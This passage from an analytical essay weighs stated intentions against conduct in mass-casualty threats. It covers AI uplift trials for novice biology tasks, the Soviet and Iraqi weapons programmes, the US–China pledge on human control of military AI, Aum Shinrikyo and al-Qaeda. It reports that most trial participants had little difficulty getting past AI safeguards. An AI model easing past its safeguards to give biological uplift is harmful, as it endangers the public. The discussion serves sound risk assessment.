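If experts are unusually peaceful, the world has been safer than the number of people with the skills would suggest, and AI removes much of that protection. If experts are unusually dangerous, the world was already running a larger risk, and AI adds comparatively little to it. The total risk after AI differs only by a factor of two between these cases, so knowing which is true matters less to a developer estimating the total future danger than to one estimating how much of it AI caused.

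Righetti assumes that experts are more willing to attack. Multiplying the report's central figures gives people with biology doctorates about two-thirds of the expected attacks by people able to carry them out, though they make up less than 0.1% of the population it considers. If no group were more willing than science graduates, their share would be 13%. The evidence that people with biology doctorates are ten times more willing than science graduates is thin, consisting mainly of expert opinion and one notorious case.

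Even so, the assumption doesn't undermine giving vetted scientists fuller access to AI models. Suppose a company gives an unfiltered model to 10,000 biologists, and that they are thirty times as likely as the general public to want a catastrophe, the ratio implied by Righetti's figures. At the illustrative rate, the expected number who want one is 0.03 among the biologists, compared with 100 among a billion ordinary users. The biologists' number is lower because their group is 100,000 times smaller, which far outweighs their higher rate.

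Motive can also lead people to develop skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people supposedly acquire only by working alongside experts. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical work to make a bomb. His case suggests that a determined person may learn more than the average novice, which is a problem for any experiment that recruits average novices. But one success doesn't show how often such people fail, and Aum Shinrikyo failed to make effective biological weapons despite having money and scientists.

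### What uplift trials measure

The chance of success is the one part of the formula that researchers can study by experiment. In an uplift trial, they give some people an AI model, restrict others to the internet, and compare how well the two groups do. Two trials from February 2026 had quite different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge and problem-solving on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds but little experience of biology, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. There were eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, that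 novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds.

An accuracy of 17% means getting about five questions in six wrong, but the questions were hard. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and experts 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI made no clear difference on one long task where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, which suggests that it helped on other tasks partly by finding the right information. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so uplift could grow as people learn to use AI, even if the models stayed the same. About 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past its safeguards.

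In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models whose safety filters were switched off. Over eight weeks, without teachers or written procedures, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

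There were too few successes in either group for that comparison to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. They also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that multiplier applied to a whole attempt, the illustrative risk of 0.005 successes a year would rise to 0.007, or to 0.013 at the top of the range. A tenfold improvement would raise it to 0.05.

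The trials conflict less than their headlines suggest, because answering questions about an experiment takes only some of the skills needed to do it. In the laboratory trial, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one. The models also gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed design work, and over the eight weeks, people who used them became less convinced that the models were helping. Both trials used models from mid-2025, and developers have since built much more capable ones. The results are therefore better evidence that people can have knowledge without practical skill than of how much help a novice could get today.

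Neither trial tested the other things an attacker would have to do, such as paying for a laboratory and keeping it secret. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped one. Righetti estimates those difficulties separately, but points out that they are not independent of laboratory skill, since someone careful and stubborn enough to finish the experiments is also more likely to cope with the rest. The participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work, and a real attacker could take much longer.

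Most would-be attackers would probably give up within a few months. Righetti used past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters to estimate how long people persist, and checked the estimate against data on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of those willing to spend a month on an attack, about half would carry on for two months, 32% for three, 16% for six and 8% for a year. By contrast, in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which lasted about two months, 84% of participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The trial therefore measured what novices can do when most of them keep attending, and is weak evidence about people who are free to give up.

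AI could raise the number of successes by saving time, as in the earlier doomsday-button example. If it cut a year's work to three months, four times as many of Righetti's would-be attackers would persist long enough to finish. In the trial, people with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, but Hong and colleagues found no significant time saving on the other tasks or on the core sequence as a whole.

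## Do states' declarations match their weapons programmes?

Population estimates of this kind are little help in judging states, because there are fewer than 200 states, only a few could kill on a very large scale, and other governments have to assess each of those few separately. The record is better than it is for lone attackers, though, because defectors, inspectors and archives have sometimes revealed what a state was doing when it made its declarations. The Soviet Union denied having a biological weapons programme while it employed tens of thousands of people in one. Iraq had destroyed its weapons stocks and truthfully denied having them, but few foreign governments believed it.

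### The Soviet biological programme

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Over the next few years it expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government presented as a civilian pharmaceutical business.

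Signing did almost nothing to constrain the Soviet government. The convention had no inspectors, and a member that suspected another of cheating could do little except complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A government that meant to cheat had, if anything, more reason to sign than an honest one, since it would gain an advantage if its rivals disarmed. Other governments could therefore infer very little about Soviet intentions from the signature.

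In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology facility, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government said the following year that it suspected a leak from the facility, but American scientists were divided. When Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, thought it plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a weapons programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Meselson then took a team to the city, which found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day.

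Outsiders who judged the Soviet Union by its conduct and ignored the Biological Weapons Convention were right, but they needed luck to get their best evidence. It came from an accident, the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected about 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

The United States' declaration about its biological weapons was true. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 and had the American stocks destroyed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans were lying and changed his mind only after touring their disused sites in December 1991. Officials who hide weapons work behind vaccine factories may suspect a rival of doing the same. Soviet officials' disbelief also gave them a reason to continue, since they thought they were keeping up with an American programme that no longer existed.

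### Iraq's denials

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and would end its oil embargo only if Iraq disarmed. Iraq declared some weapons, hid others, and secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden without keeping records that could prove it. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the group's Duelfer report, records that one of Saddam Hussein's advisers said secretly destroying weapons without records had done Iraq about as much harm as invading Kuwait.

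Iraq then lost its remaining credibility. On 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. The next month Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The government guessed what he would tell the UN, withdrew its declaration and admitted to a larger programme. Officials also took UN inspectors to Kamil's chicken farm to see boxes of weapons documents, hoping to blame him for hiding them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, suggesting that someone had just thrown dirt over them.

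The documents were genuine. According to a CIA review quoted by PJ Media (2012), Iraq's statements by the end of that year were "for the most part, accurate". Iraq became more truthful at almost exactly the time when outsiders had the best reason to stop believing it. In Time's summary of the agency's explanation, analysts believed Saddam was still lying because he used to lie about his weapons.

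In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies gave their joint view of Iraq's weapons programmes in a National Intelligence Estimate. A presidential commission later compared the estimate with the survey group's findings. The table is based on *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's 2005 report.

| Subject | What the agencies concluded in 2002 | What searchers found after the invasion |
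|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq had restarted its programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade | No evidence of an attempt to rebuild the programme after 1991 |
| Biological weapons | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq had resumed production and probably held up to 500 tonnes | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
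| Missiles | Some had a longer range than the UN allowed | The agencies were right |

The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden a pre-1991 nuclear programme far larger than anyone abroad had thought, and could not account for weapons it had once declared. The mistake came later, when analysts stopped treating their suspicion as a hypothesis and began to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Some took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was hiding the weapons well.

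For example, most of the agencies thought Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. Analysts could have checked this, because in 1996 Iraq had shown inspectors rockets made from tubes of the same material and dimensions. Instead they called the explanation a cover story, and the survey group later concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Iraq would have made its general denial whether or not it was true, but its statement about the tubes was much better evidence because it was specific and outsiders already had the means to test it.

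The inspections of 2002 and 2003 should also have made analysts less confident that Iraq had stocks of banned chemical or biological agents. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and made 731 visits to 411 sites before leaving the following March, without finding significant stocks. An analyst who had initially thought it 90% likely that Iraq had such stocks should have lowered that estimate to about 82% if inspectors had a 50% chance of finding any that existed, or to about 47% if they had a 90% chance. Leaving the estimate unchanged would have meant assuming that the inspectors had no chance of finding them, which is hard to defend after several hundred visits.

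The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change their judgements. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the commission's report covered only the intelligence failure and not the policy failure. A decision to go to war rarely rests on intelligence agencies alone, particularly when there is no evidence that the other state plans to attack.

### What Saddam wanted

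Iraq's denial was true, but Saddam had not given up on such weapons. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he wanted the UN to lift its sanctions and intended to rebuild his weapons programmes afterwards. He had no written plan and no staff working on one. His lieutenants understood his aim from their long acquaintance with him and his occasional remarks. His main reason was Iran, whose offensives he believed chemical weapons had stopped in the 1980s. He also believed that fear of his arsenal had kept American troops out of Baghdad in 1991.

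The UN would lift sanctions only if it was sure he had disarmed, but Iran might be more cautious if it was unsure. He never described the ambiguity as a policy, according to a cousin who served as one of his advisers, but he wanted to avoid looking weak.

Saddam also confused his own side. Generals believed that Iraq had hidden weapons until December 2002, when he told them that it had none and their morale collapsed. The minister of military industrialisation, who knew as much about Iraqi weapons as almost anybody, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because President George W. Bush seemed so certain. American analysts had based their confidence partly on Iraq's own behaviour.

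Much of this evidence comes from interviews with prisoners who expected to stand trial and had good reason to blame Saddam. But the missile programme supports their account of his ambitions. The UN allowed Iraq missiles with a range of up to 150 km, and one model flew 183 km in tests. In findings published with *Regime Strategic Intent*, the survey group described plans for missiles that could reach up to 1,000 km, none of which went into production. Saddam almost certainly wanted banned weapons in 2003, even though Iraq almost certainly had none.

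Saddam's private statements are not much easier to interpret than his public ones. In a recording from January 1991, just before the Gulf War, he tells officials to have chemical and biological weapons ready for use against Riyadh, Jeddah and every Israeli city, "even if we have to destroy everybody". Foreigners could not hear him, so he was not trying to frighten them, and his forces did move weapons to airfields and other sites. But they never fired them at the coalition or Israel. Iraq later told the UN that the weapons were only for retaliation if somebody attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. When an American interviewer asked Saddam in 2004 why he had held back, he answered, "Do you think we are mad?" The recording is good evidence that he was willing to kill civilians on a huge scale in some circumstances, but poor evidence that he had decided to do so.

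During American and British air strikes in December 1998, Saddam had Iraq's ruling council secretly cancel its acceptance of every UN resolution since the Gulf War. He signed three copies, and the council never published the decision. Two of the officials involved said they knew of nothing done as a result, although the Iraq Survey Group thought that some later weapons-related work might be connected with it. The decision may have been mainly for Saddam's pride or his place in Iraqi history, though I would have expected a secret, formal decision to be among the most reliable statements a government can make.

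### What leaders and intelligence agencies noticed

Officials who hear the same declarations often come to different conclusions because they pay attention to different things. Yarhi-Milo's archival study covers leaders and intelligence agencies in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany, and the United States facing the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

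Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler three times in September 1938, while Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. After the first meeting Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon". He told his cabinet that he had some personal influence over Hitler, but several ministers thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. The heads of the armed forces, who judged Germany mainly by how fast it was rearming, had estimated in April 1938 that it would not be ready for war before January 1942. The army's attaché in Berlin came closer that November, reporting that war was likely in the autumn of 1939.

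Four decades later, Carter's advisers interpreted the same Soviet actions differently. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, concluded from Soviet involvement in Ethiopia in 1978 that Moscow had a larger design. He sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and it did not mention Soviet military strength. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were taking opportunities as they arose, and he still thought so after they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion changed Carter's mind about Soviet aims. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they had an understanding, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal.

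The intelligence agencies barely mentioned such actions. They argued about the size and quality of Soviet forces, and those that thought the forces were stronger also thought Soviet aims were more aggressive. They sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then using those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

Under Reagan the two groups diverged further. Reagan held four summits with Mikhail Gorbachev, came to call him a friend, and by mid-1988 no longer thought the Soviet Union was bent on expansion. He had stronger evidence than their personal contact, since Gorbachev had accepted unequal cuts in missiles and begun withdrawing from Afghanistan. None of this changed the mind of Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until 1987. The intelligence agencies did not revise their view until mid-1989, and they still warned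 in an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell that the Soviet bloc might attack Western Europe without provocation.

Yarhi-Milo states that she did not examine whether observers such as Chamberlain, Reagan and the intelligence agencies were correct, because she would first have had to establish what Nazi and Soviet leaders themselves believed their intentions to be. Her study therefore shows which evidence people used, but it can't show which evidence is best. The British comparison is also weaker than the American ones, because the Foreign Office, not the armed forces, was responsible for political intelligence.

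Gorbachev's case shows how hard the scoring would be, because a leader can be sincere about one subject while lying, or tolerating other people's lies, about another. The Soviet Union was still running Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme, while Reagan was learning to trust Gorbachev. Reagan seems to have been right that the Soviet Union no longer wanted to expand, but he could learn nothing about Biopreparat from his impression of Gorbachev.

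Leaders still judge each other in person. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016) for *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo recalled George W. Bush saying he had looked Vladimir Putin in the eye and seen his soul. She called this method highly biased, but thought leaders were right to see such meetings as an opportunity.

### Hitler's incompatible goals

Germany's leader declared conflicting goals, so officials who wanted to take them seriously had to decide which to believe. In *Mein Kampf*, published in 1925 and 1926, Hitler wrote that Germany must take land in the east, mainly from Russia. Once in power, he gave speeches about peace, signed a non-aggression pact with Poland, and assured Britain that he had no territorial ambitions in western Europe apart from the Rhineland. In September 1938 he said publicly that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, but German troops occupied Prague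 less than six months later.

By 1934 Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, was urging colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves", by which he meant Hitler's writings and the daily flow of German speeches, broadcasts and schoolbooks. Sir Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin from 1937, gave more weight to Germany's assurances. He said he would doubt its good faith towards Britain if it went back on the 1935 agreement that limited its navy. Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939, a month after taking Prague and four months before the war. Henderson's test was reasonable, but Germany could easily pass it until it was nearly ready to fight.

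There were reasons to believe Mein Kampf over Hitler's assurances of peace. He gave the assurances to governments that might otherwise have rearmed faster or formed alliances against him, so he had good reason to give them whether or not they were true. He wrote the book for his own followers, and the Nazi state later spent years teaching its citizens views closer to the book than to the assurances. A peaceful government would have had little reason to prepare its population for war just to deceive foreigners.

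The choice was less obvious in 1934 than it looks now. Hitler had written *Mein Kampf* as a failed revolutionary, and politicians often drop their early programmes once they have to govern. Historians have argued ever since about how closely he followed it. Vansittart himself thought at first that Germany's expansionist aims were limited.

Hitler also declared a catastrophic aim in public. On 30 January 1939 he told the German parliament that another world war would bring about the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe. Germany and its collaborators went on to murder about six million Jews. Many historians doubt that he had settled on systematic murder by the date of the speech, so it may not have expressed intent in the strict sense. But it did express the wish of a man who commanded a state and would soon start the war he described. Proof of a settled plan would not have been available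 until after the killing had begun.

### Human control of military AI

Declarations about AI are harder to check than any of these. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump and the Chinese government described the talks differently, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

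| Speaker | Words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Humans involved in "any military decisions"; no autonomy for "major military actions" | Military AI |
| Donald Trump | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump gave no details |
| Chinese government | AI "always under human control" | AI in general |

All three could be honest accounts of the same conversation, but they would restrain an army differently. Even Bessent's remarks contain two rules. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes the first, which covers "any" decision. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also includes the second, which covers "major" actions. Under the first rule, a drone could not fire at a single truck unless a person took part in the decision. Under the second it could, and perhaps a thousand drones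 could fire at a thousand trucks if each shot counted as a minor action.

The word "involved" is just as vague. If a system proposes 600 targets an hour and one officer has to approve or reject each one, the officer has six seconds per target and will probably approve nearly all of them. The government could truthfully say that a human was involved in every decision, even though an observer could reasonably say that the machine had made them.

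Bessent made these remarks on television, and the Chinese government has publicly endorsed human control in its own words, but nobody outside the talks can confirm that Xi accepted Bessent's wording. No written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House included in its written summary.

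Writing the promise down would not make either side keep it. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it the whole time it was a member. A written text would still help, because other governments could cite a specific clause when accusing a state of breaking it. At present, if a Chinese or American weapon selected and attacked a target by itself, its owner could say that the action was not major, or that nobody had ever agreed to the rule.

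Compliance would be difficult to verify even with a well-drafted text. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether a drone's software waits for an officer's approval. An inspector who read the code would not know what a later update changed. Agencies that are best at counting hardware will presumably count drones and AI chips, but a military needs these whether or not it keeps humans in charge.

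A military's purchases may give indirect evidence of whether it intends to keep a promise that people will approve strikes. Keeping the promise requires reliable communications with its weapons, so the military has to spend money protecting those communications from jamming. Buying large numbers of weapons designed to choose targets after losing contact with their operators would count against the promise, though not conclusively, since a commander might want such weapons only for emergencies.

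A better reason to give the promise some credit is that both leaders probably want to keep it. Neither gains from a machine that can start a war without permission. But each may be tempted to remove human control if the other appears to have done so, because the slower side might lose. Biopreparat's staff carried on partly because they wrongly thought the Americans were cheating. Two militaries that both preferred human control could give it up for the same reason.

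A state would benefit from being able to prove that it had kept its word. Iraq could not do this in 2003 because it had destroyed its weapons without keeping adequate records. A military that really does require human approval for strikes could keep tamper-resistant logs of who approved each one and how long they took, and agree to show the relevant logs after an incident. But the logs would reveal a good deal about how it fights, so even an honest military might refuse to share them.

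## Have groups that declared mass-casualty aims pursued them?

Governments that suspected the Soviet Union or Iraq knew whom to watch, but hardly anyone outside Japan was watching Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its members had by then been committing murder for six years. Al-Qaeda's leaders, by contrast, said openly that they wanted weapons of mass destruction. The American government believed them after 2001, but the organisation has never managed to attack the United States with one.

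### From preventing Armageddon to causing it

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account of Aum's weapons work in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Between 2008 and 2012 they interviewed former leaders of the cult in Tokyo, several of them on death row. The prison limited each interview to an hour and banned recordings, and Seiichi Endo, who had run the biological programme, refused to take part. The prisoners had some incentive to claim they were only following orders, but the courts had already convicted them, and they often admitted their guilt.

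Aum began as a yoga school. In 1986 its founder, Shoko Asahara, was teaching his followers not to kill. He said that spiritual practice could prevent a coming catastrophe if at least 30,000 people gave up ordinary life and reached enlightenment. By the end of 1988 Aum had 117 monks and nuns, and Asahara now promised to save only the cult's own members. In 1989 he decided to hasten Armageddon. He told Fumihiro Joyu, later the cult's spokesman, to prepare to turn Aum from a religious organisation into a military one.

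Asahara then saw a chance to take power legally. Aum put up 25 candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990, and he reasoned that defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with the destruction. He won 1,783 votes out of about 500,000.

The table compares what Aum said with what its inner circle did. Several of the statements come from *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff inquiry by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

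| Date | What Asahara said | What his inner circle did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | Aum must enter politics to avert Armageddon | Murdered a lawyer who had criticised the cult, with his wife and one-year-old son, in November |
| March 1990 | Great disasters are coming, such as a biological attack | Began spraying Tokyo with what they hoped was botulinum toxin |
| 1993 | A US-led alliance will attack Japan and kill nine in ten people in its large cities | Sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo and made their first sarin |
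| April 1994 | Aircraft are spraying the cult with sarin | Had already tried twice to kill the head of a rival religion with sarin |
| March 1995 | Aum had nothing to do with the subway attack | Had carried it out |

Asahara's doctrine changed after his conduct did. In early 1989 his lieutenants strangled a member who wanted to leave and who knew they had covered up an accidental death. That April Asahara preached that an enlightened person may kill somebody to save them from a worse rebirth. Monitoring his sermons for a justification of killing would therefore have given no warning of the first murder.

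Danzig and colleagues note that Aum, unlike many other terrorist groups, didn't advertise violent aims. It usually predicted that other people would cause mass death. It came closest to declaring such an aim itself in April 1990, at a seminar for about 1,000 followers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara said there that purifying the world required mass destruction. He was stating a belief about what ought to happen, and he didn't tell the audience that his lieutenants were already trying to bring it about.

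An analyst would have had trouble picking out Aum by its prophecies alone. Peaceful groups also preach that the end is near, and Japan had recognised about 200,000 religious groups since 1947, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Asahara's sermon about sarin was much better evidence, because many groups feel persecuted but very few complain of attacks with a particular nerve agent. He gave the sermon two months before Aum's members killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto.

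The leaders were not candid in private either. Masami Tsuchiya, the cult's best chemist, says that Hideo Murai, a senior leader, told him Aum was in danger of chemical attack and needed a little sarin to learn to recognise it. Tsuchiya says he believed this. Murai then told him to make about 70 tonnes. The quantity was far better evidence of the cult's intentions than Murai's explanation, because learning to detect sarin requires only a small amount.

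### What the police noticed

Aum's conduct gave Japanese police ample reason to investigate it before the subway attack. When the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto and his family disappeared in November 1989, relatives found an Aum badge in their flat. Aum members had murdered the family, and by the time police went to question the cult 16 days later, Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany. In 1993 people living near an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Police took samples, but Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack in June 1994, detectives focused on a local victim who kept weedkiller at home.

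That November police found traces of sarin production in the soil beside Aum's main compound. They still could not prosecute, because Japan had no law against making poison gas. Aum's registration as a religion, which Tokyo granted in August 1989, also protected it. Officials told the Senate inquiry that police were reluctant to investigate religious groups even for crimes. Fingerprints eventually linked a member to a kidnapping, and police planned a raid for 22 March 1995. Aum found out and attacked the subway lines around police headquarters on 20 March.

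Foreign agencies knew even less about Aum. A senior American law enforcement official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "they weren't on our radar screen", although the group had been buying equipment in the United States and had tens of thousands of followers in Russia.

A spy inside Aum might have helped less than expected. Danzig and colleagues point out that someone who knew only about its nuclear plans, which involved looking for uranium in Australia, would have thought the group malicious but basically harmless, while someone who knew only about its chemical work would have thought it formidable. Asahara's former doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, also told them that the group's plans changed with Asahara's moods.

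Police attention never deterred the cult, but it did reduce the harm. In January 1995 a newspaper reported the traces in the soil, and Aum's leaders panicked and ordered the destruction of their chemical weapons, including about 20 litres of sarin. They made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry from a leftover ingredient, and it was about half as potent as what they had used in Matsumoto. The attack killed 13 people. The official count of the injured is more than 6,000, but it consists mainly of people who sought compensation, and probably only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. The coming police raid also prompted the attack, however, so police attention only made it less deadly.

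### What Aum's money bought

Japanese officials put Aum's assets at more than $1 billion, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The cult took members' savings and sold computers, noodles and Asahara's bathwater. It spent about $7 million on the election and, by a United Nations estimate, $30 million on a factory to produce sarin by the tonne. About 100 members worked at the factory, but it never produced any sarin. The sarin that killed 21 people in Matsumoto and Tokyo came from small laboratories.

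Aum's biological programme killed nobody. Its members probably sprayed Tokyo between 20 and 40 times in 1990 and another 10 to 20 times in the summer of 1993, but nobody fell ill. Danzig and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Aum never had a dangerous organism. The anthrax bacteria that police sampled belonged to a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine, although Endo had assured his colleagues that he had made it lethal.

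Endo had trained to study viruses, but his programme relied on bacteria. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when launching the study that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can work from written instructions. Tsuchiya was also a better chemist than Endo was a biologist, so the programmes differed partly because of who happened to join.

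The way Aum was organised made these problems worse. To keep the work secret, its leaders gave it to trusted members rather than to the people best qualified for it. Endo owed his rank largely to his religious standing and his fundraising, so his programme survived repeated failures. A failed release could also have several causes, and he blamed the sprayers. The chemists, by contrast, could quickly find out whether a batch was effective. In December 1993, a truck caught fire during an attack and the sarin nearly killed one of the attackers, which left little doubt that it worked.

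*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that mass killing with biological weapons is considerably harder than many people had alleged, since a rich and highly motivated group could not do it. According to Bleek, Asahara instead concluded from this failure that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

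Early reports exaggerated the success of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme. The Senate inquiry listed anthrax, botulism and Q fever among the biological weapons Aum had produced. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) treats the literature on the subject as a case study in the "serial propagation of misinformation".

Danzig and colleagues warn against taking comfort from Aum's incompetence. The cult kept returning to the work after accidents, arrests and years of failure, and its second sarin truck was much better than its first. Nakagawa believed that the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He knew the project well, but he was a doctor, not an engineer, and nobody can test his claim.

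### Al-Qaeda's duty, boast and permission

Al-Qaeda's leaders were much more explicit than Asahara. Years before the attacks of September 2001, Osama bin Laden described acquiring weapons of mass destruction as a "Muslim religious duty" (Harmouch, 2025, *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*). On 8 November 2001, a month into the American war in Afghanistan, he told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that al-Qaeda might reply in kind if the United States used chemical or nuclear weapons. "We have the weapons as deterrent," he added. In May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric, Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd, issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, approving the use of such weapons against large numbers of American civilians.

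These statements are evidence of different things. When bin Laden spoke of duty, he expressed a wish to acquire the weapons but did not say what he would do with them. In November he claimed that he already had them and was holding them in reserve. Al-Fahd's ruling gave permission, which could have removed a moral objection but did not commit anyone to an attack.

The statement about duty was broadly sincere. According to Harmouch, al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. In Afghanistan it recruited Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with American training, who set up a laboratory to work on anthrax. American forces later found laboratories, plans for making chemical weapons, and videotapes of experiments with cyanide. Al-Qaeda therefore began this work before al-Fahd gave permission, just as Asahara's followers killed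 before he preached that killing could be right.

The nuclear part of the claim to possess a deterrent was almost certainly a bluff. Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism scholar, reviewed the record in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the West Point military academy. He describes bin Laden's meeting with Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had lost his job in Pakistan's nuclear programme because of his militant views. Bin Laden said that he had material for a bomb, and Mahmood drew him a sketch of one. Bergen thinks al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste. Harmouch reports that a test in Cyprus found the Sudanese uranium genuine, but that does not mean it could be used in a bomb.

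Bin Laden had good reason to bluff about his weapons in November 2001, because he gained some protection if Washington believed him and lost very little otherwise. Saddam's ambiguity towards Iran had worked in much the same way. An actor's claims about what it already has can be less reliable than its statements about what it wants, because claiming to have weapons may deter enemies, while stating a wish seldom does.

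### Bergen and Harmouch

In a September 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, under the heading "a history of hype", Bergen argues that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped take the United States to war in Iraq, while actual terrorists experimented with crude weapons that killed few people. Aum had scientists and a fortune, but its attack on a crowded subway killed 13 people. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and the CIA officer who led the campaign against the bombers said the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. The Islamic State had low-grade mustard agent and once ruled more people than live in New York City, but it still could not build an effective weapons programme.

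Harmouch, who runs a national security consultancy, sees sustained ambition in the same history. She lists further plots, including one in Jordan in 2004 that involved 20 tons of industrial chemicals, and says that al-Qaeda failed because the United States and its allies destroyed its laboratories and killed or captured its specialists. Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, gave American agencies most of the credit for the absence of al-Qaeda attacks on American soil in the years after 2001. Harmouch believes that the ambition is undiminished, but that the pressure on al-Qaeda has weakened since American troops left Afghanistan.

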